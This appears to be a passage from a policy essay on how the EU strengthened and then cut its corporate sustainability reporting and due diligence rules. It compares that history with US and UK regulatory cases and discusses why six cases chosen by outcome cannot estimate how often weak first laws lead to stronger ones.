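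In 2021 the European Commission published the review that the first directive required. According to the preamble to *Directive (EU) 2022/2464* (2022), the review found that many companies left out important information, that reports were unreliable and hard to compare, and that many companies whose information people needed did not have to report at all. The review therefore helped provide evidence that the first law had failed, and the Commission had the power to propose a replacement.

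The 2014 law had also let member states go further, and the preamble warns that they might fill the gaps with increasingly different rules, which would raise costs for companies operating across borders.

The preamble also cites investors' growing demand for comparable data on companies' environmental and social risks. It attributes part of the increase to other EU laws that had made fund managers disclose such risks, and part to changes that would have happened anyway, but doesn't say how large either part was. No single disaster prompted the new directive, but climate politics also helped, because the Commission had promised in 2019 to review the reporting rules as part of its European Green Deal.

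The table shows how far the rules went and where the cuts left them.

| Law | Companies covered | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 reporting directive | Large listed companies, banks and insurers with more than 500 employees | Report on social and environmental matters |
| 2022 reporting directive | All large companies and most smaller listed ones | Report in detail against EU standards, with an outside check |
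| 2024 due diligence directive | More than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million | Find and address abuses in their operations and supply chains |
| Reporting after the 2026 cuts | More than 1,000 employees and turnover above €450 million | Report against shorter standards, with an outside check |
| Due diligence after the 2026 cuts | More than 5,000 employees and turnover above €1.5 billion | A narrower duty, from July 2029 |

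The Commission proposed the cuts on 26 February 2025. That April, the EU postponed reporting by two years for companies that had not yet started, and due diligence by one year, according to Mondaq's *Simplification In Action*. The final cuts took effect on 18 March 2026, before the 2024 directive applied to any company. The European Parliament's *Certain corporate sustainability reporting and due diligence requirements (Omnibus I)* puts the maximum fine for breaking the due diligence rules at 3% of worldwide turnover. The EU also removed its common rules on civil liability and the duty to adopt a climate transition plan, according to EUbusiness' *EU to reduce sustainability reporting requirements for companies*.

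The Commission also cut the mandatory data points in the reporting standards by more than 60% and expected each company's reporting costs to fall by more than 30%, according to The Brussels Times' *EU slashes sustainability reporting requirements by 70% to ease business burdens*. The new standards came into force on 10 November 2026 and apply to financial years starting from January 2027 (XBRL's *Revised ESRS become law*). Most member states were still writing the narrower reporting rules into national law in mid-November, according to Legal 500's *ESG Insights* (2026).

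Lawmakers justified the cuts by pointing to the cost of the rules. The preamble to the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) cites a report on European competitiveness that called both the reporting and due diligence rules "a major source of regulatory burden". Foreign governments also applied pressure. *EU Trade Deals Must Uphold The Due Diligence Rules Europe Passed* (García Esteban, 2026) notes that a trade deal with the United States commits the EU to ensuring that the due diligence directive does not unduly restrict transatlantic trade. The cuts are closer to Jacobs and Weaver's account of policies that undermine their own support than to legislative fatigue, because critics objected that the EU had done too much.

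The rules are now weaker for some companies than they were in 2014. A large listed company with 700 employees had to report under the original directive, but EU law will no longer require this from 2027. But a private company with 3,000 employees and €900 million in turnover was exempt in 2014 and is now covered.

The EU also abandoned a plan to make the outside checks stricter. The 2022 directive at first required only "limited assurance", in which an auditor reports whether anything suggests that the information is wrong. The Commission was due to adopt standards for a more thorough check by October 2028, if a study found it feasible. The 2026 directive dropped the more thorough check and postponed the standards for the limited one to July 2027. Advocates who accept a modest audit law because it is supposed to become stricter later are taking a risk, since legislators can easily cancel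 the later stage.

At the same time, the EU widened its ban on stricter national rules. Member states may no longer set their own general rules on core parts of due diligence, such as how companies identify and deal with abuses. They can still regulate specific products or situations, but not due diligence across a whole sector. The Commission must reconsider who should report, which could lead to a wider reporting duty again. But until the EU changes the due diligence rules, a country that finds them too weak can strengthen them only in limited ways.

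### The six cases compared

The next table sets these cases beside cigarettes, chemicals and UK supply chains, where stronger laws took much longer or have not yet arrived.

| First law | Blocked other rules? | Agency with staff? | Usable evidence? | Visible disaster afterwards? | Time to a stronger law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US air pollution, 1963 and 1967 | State standards for new cars, except in California | Yes | Yes, on health effects | New York smog of 1966, before the second act | 7 years from 1963, 3 from 1967 |
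| US drugs, 1906 | No | Yes | Yes, on dangerous products that were legal | Yes, in 1937 | 32 years |
| EU reporting, 2014 | No | No EU regulator | Yes, mostly on its own failure | No single event | 8 years to broader reporting, 10 to due diligence, then cuts |
| US cigarettes, 1965 | Yes | No cigarette regulator | Yes, in regular federal reports on smoking | No single event | 5 years to a broadcast advertising ban, 44 to FDA authority |
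| US chemicals, 1976 | Some state rules, once the EPA had acted | Yes, the existing EPA | Little | Yes, but Congress responded with other laws | 40 years |
| UK supply chains, 2015 | No | No regulator for the statements | Some, on poor compliance | No single event | None after 11 years |

No feature separates the first three cases from the last three. Having agency staff helped with drugs and air pollution, but the EPA also had staff to enforce the chemicals act and could do little with it. The difference between these cases seems to be what the law let officials learn. Wiley's chemists could buy a product and test it themselves, whereas the EPA already needed evidence of risk before it could make a company produce any.

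The 1965 cigarette law required regular federal reports on the health effects of smoking, so Congress had better evidence on cigarettes than on almost any other product. It still took decades to authorise the FDA to regulate them, because industry opposition influenced Congress more than the evidence did.

A disaster seems to help most when it exposes a specific gap in the first law. The 1937 poisoning did this clearly, because the government had to rely on one word on a label. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide factory in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Congress responded with a law on emergency planning and reporting chemical releases, but did not fix the central weakness of the 1976 chemicals act. The attack on Hugging Face is more like the 1937 case, because SB 53's definition of an incident might not have covered it.

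Preemption is the feature whose effect depends most on the details. The 1967 ban on state car standards still let federal officials regulate cars, while the cigarette act stopped both the states and the FTC from requiring other warnings. When a preemption clause also limits the federal agency, companies have less reason to negotiate because they already have a uniform rule that is hard to make stricter.

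The EU and the UK are the hardest pair to explain by these features. They passed disclosure laws within a year of each other, and neither law had a dedicated regulator or banned stricter rules. Reviews found serious problems with both. The EU replaced its law in eight years, while UK ministers promised changes in 2020 and did not introduce a bill until 2026. Political will explains the difference better than the design of the first laws, because the Commission wanted a stronger law and British ministers did not want one enough to find time for it.

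Even that contrast may not last. Legislation stalled in the UK, but the government has promised a due diligence law for companies with turnover above £350 million. If it keeps that promise, the UK law will cover smaller companies than the EU's, which starts at €1.5 billion.

### Why six cases can't give a rate

If someone picks three weak first laws that led to stronger ones and three that stalled, the even split results from how they chose the laws and doesn't show how often weak first laws lead to stronger ones. It would be easy to find three of each whether 10 or 180 of every 200 weak first laws led to stronger ones.

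Which group a law belongs in also depends on when one looks. In 1936 the drug law would have looked like a first statute that had stalled for 30 years. The cigarette law would count as a success if the standard were whether any stronger law passed within ten years, because Congress banned broadcast advertising in 1970. The EU case looked like a clear success in 2024 and looks mixed now.

Historians' choice of cases can also exaggerate the importance of disasters. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) opens by noting that scholars commonly say new regulatory statutes follow crises, tragedies or scandals. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 100 disasters lead to a new law, and that two more laws pass without a disaster. A historian who studies only the 12 laws will find a disaster before 10 of them, or 83%, but will miss the 90 disasters that led to no law.

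Cases chosen by outcome can still suggest which features to investigate, but six are too few to test them. A feature present in three of the six cases but unrelated to the outcome would match the three successes exactly, by chance, one time in 20. With four such features, assuming they are independent, the chance that at least one would match is nearly one in five. A perfect match would therefore have been weak evidence, and no feature in the table matches perfectly.

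Even one case is hard to explain. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform*, Law and Libecap's study of the 1906 drug act, begins with three competing views of why federal regulation grew in that period.

Estimating the share of weak first statutes that led to stricter laws would require a full list of first statutes, including the forgotten ones. Peters and Hogwood's count of changes to US federal organisations is much closer to such a list than six chosen histories are. But it can't provide that share, because a reorganised agency may end up with more power or less.

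The US states would be a good place to measure that share. Researchers could list every state law since, say, 1970 that required companies only to disclose a risk, in fields from toxic chemicals to data breaches, and record when each state next imposed a stricter duty on the same subject. They would have to account for recent laws having had less time to be strengthened. They would also need to include states that had no disclosure law, to see how often legislatures go straight to the stricter duty.

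States that pass a disclosure law probably care more about the subject than states that pass nothing, so even a complete list would make the first law look more helpful than it was. A better comparison would use states where a disclosure bill passed or failed by one or two votes, because chance would have decided many of those results. Any one field may have too few such votes, so researchers might have to combine several fields.
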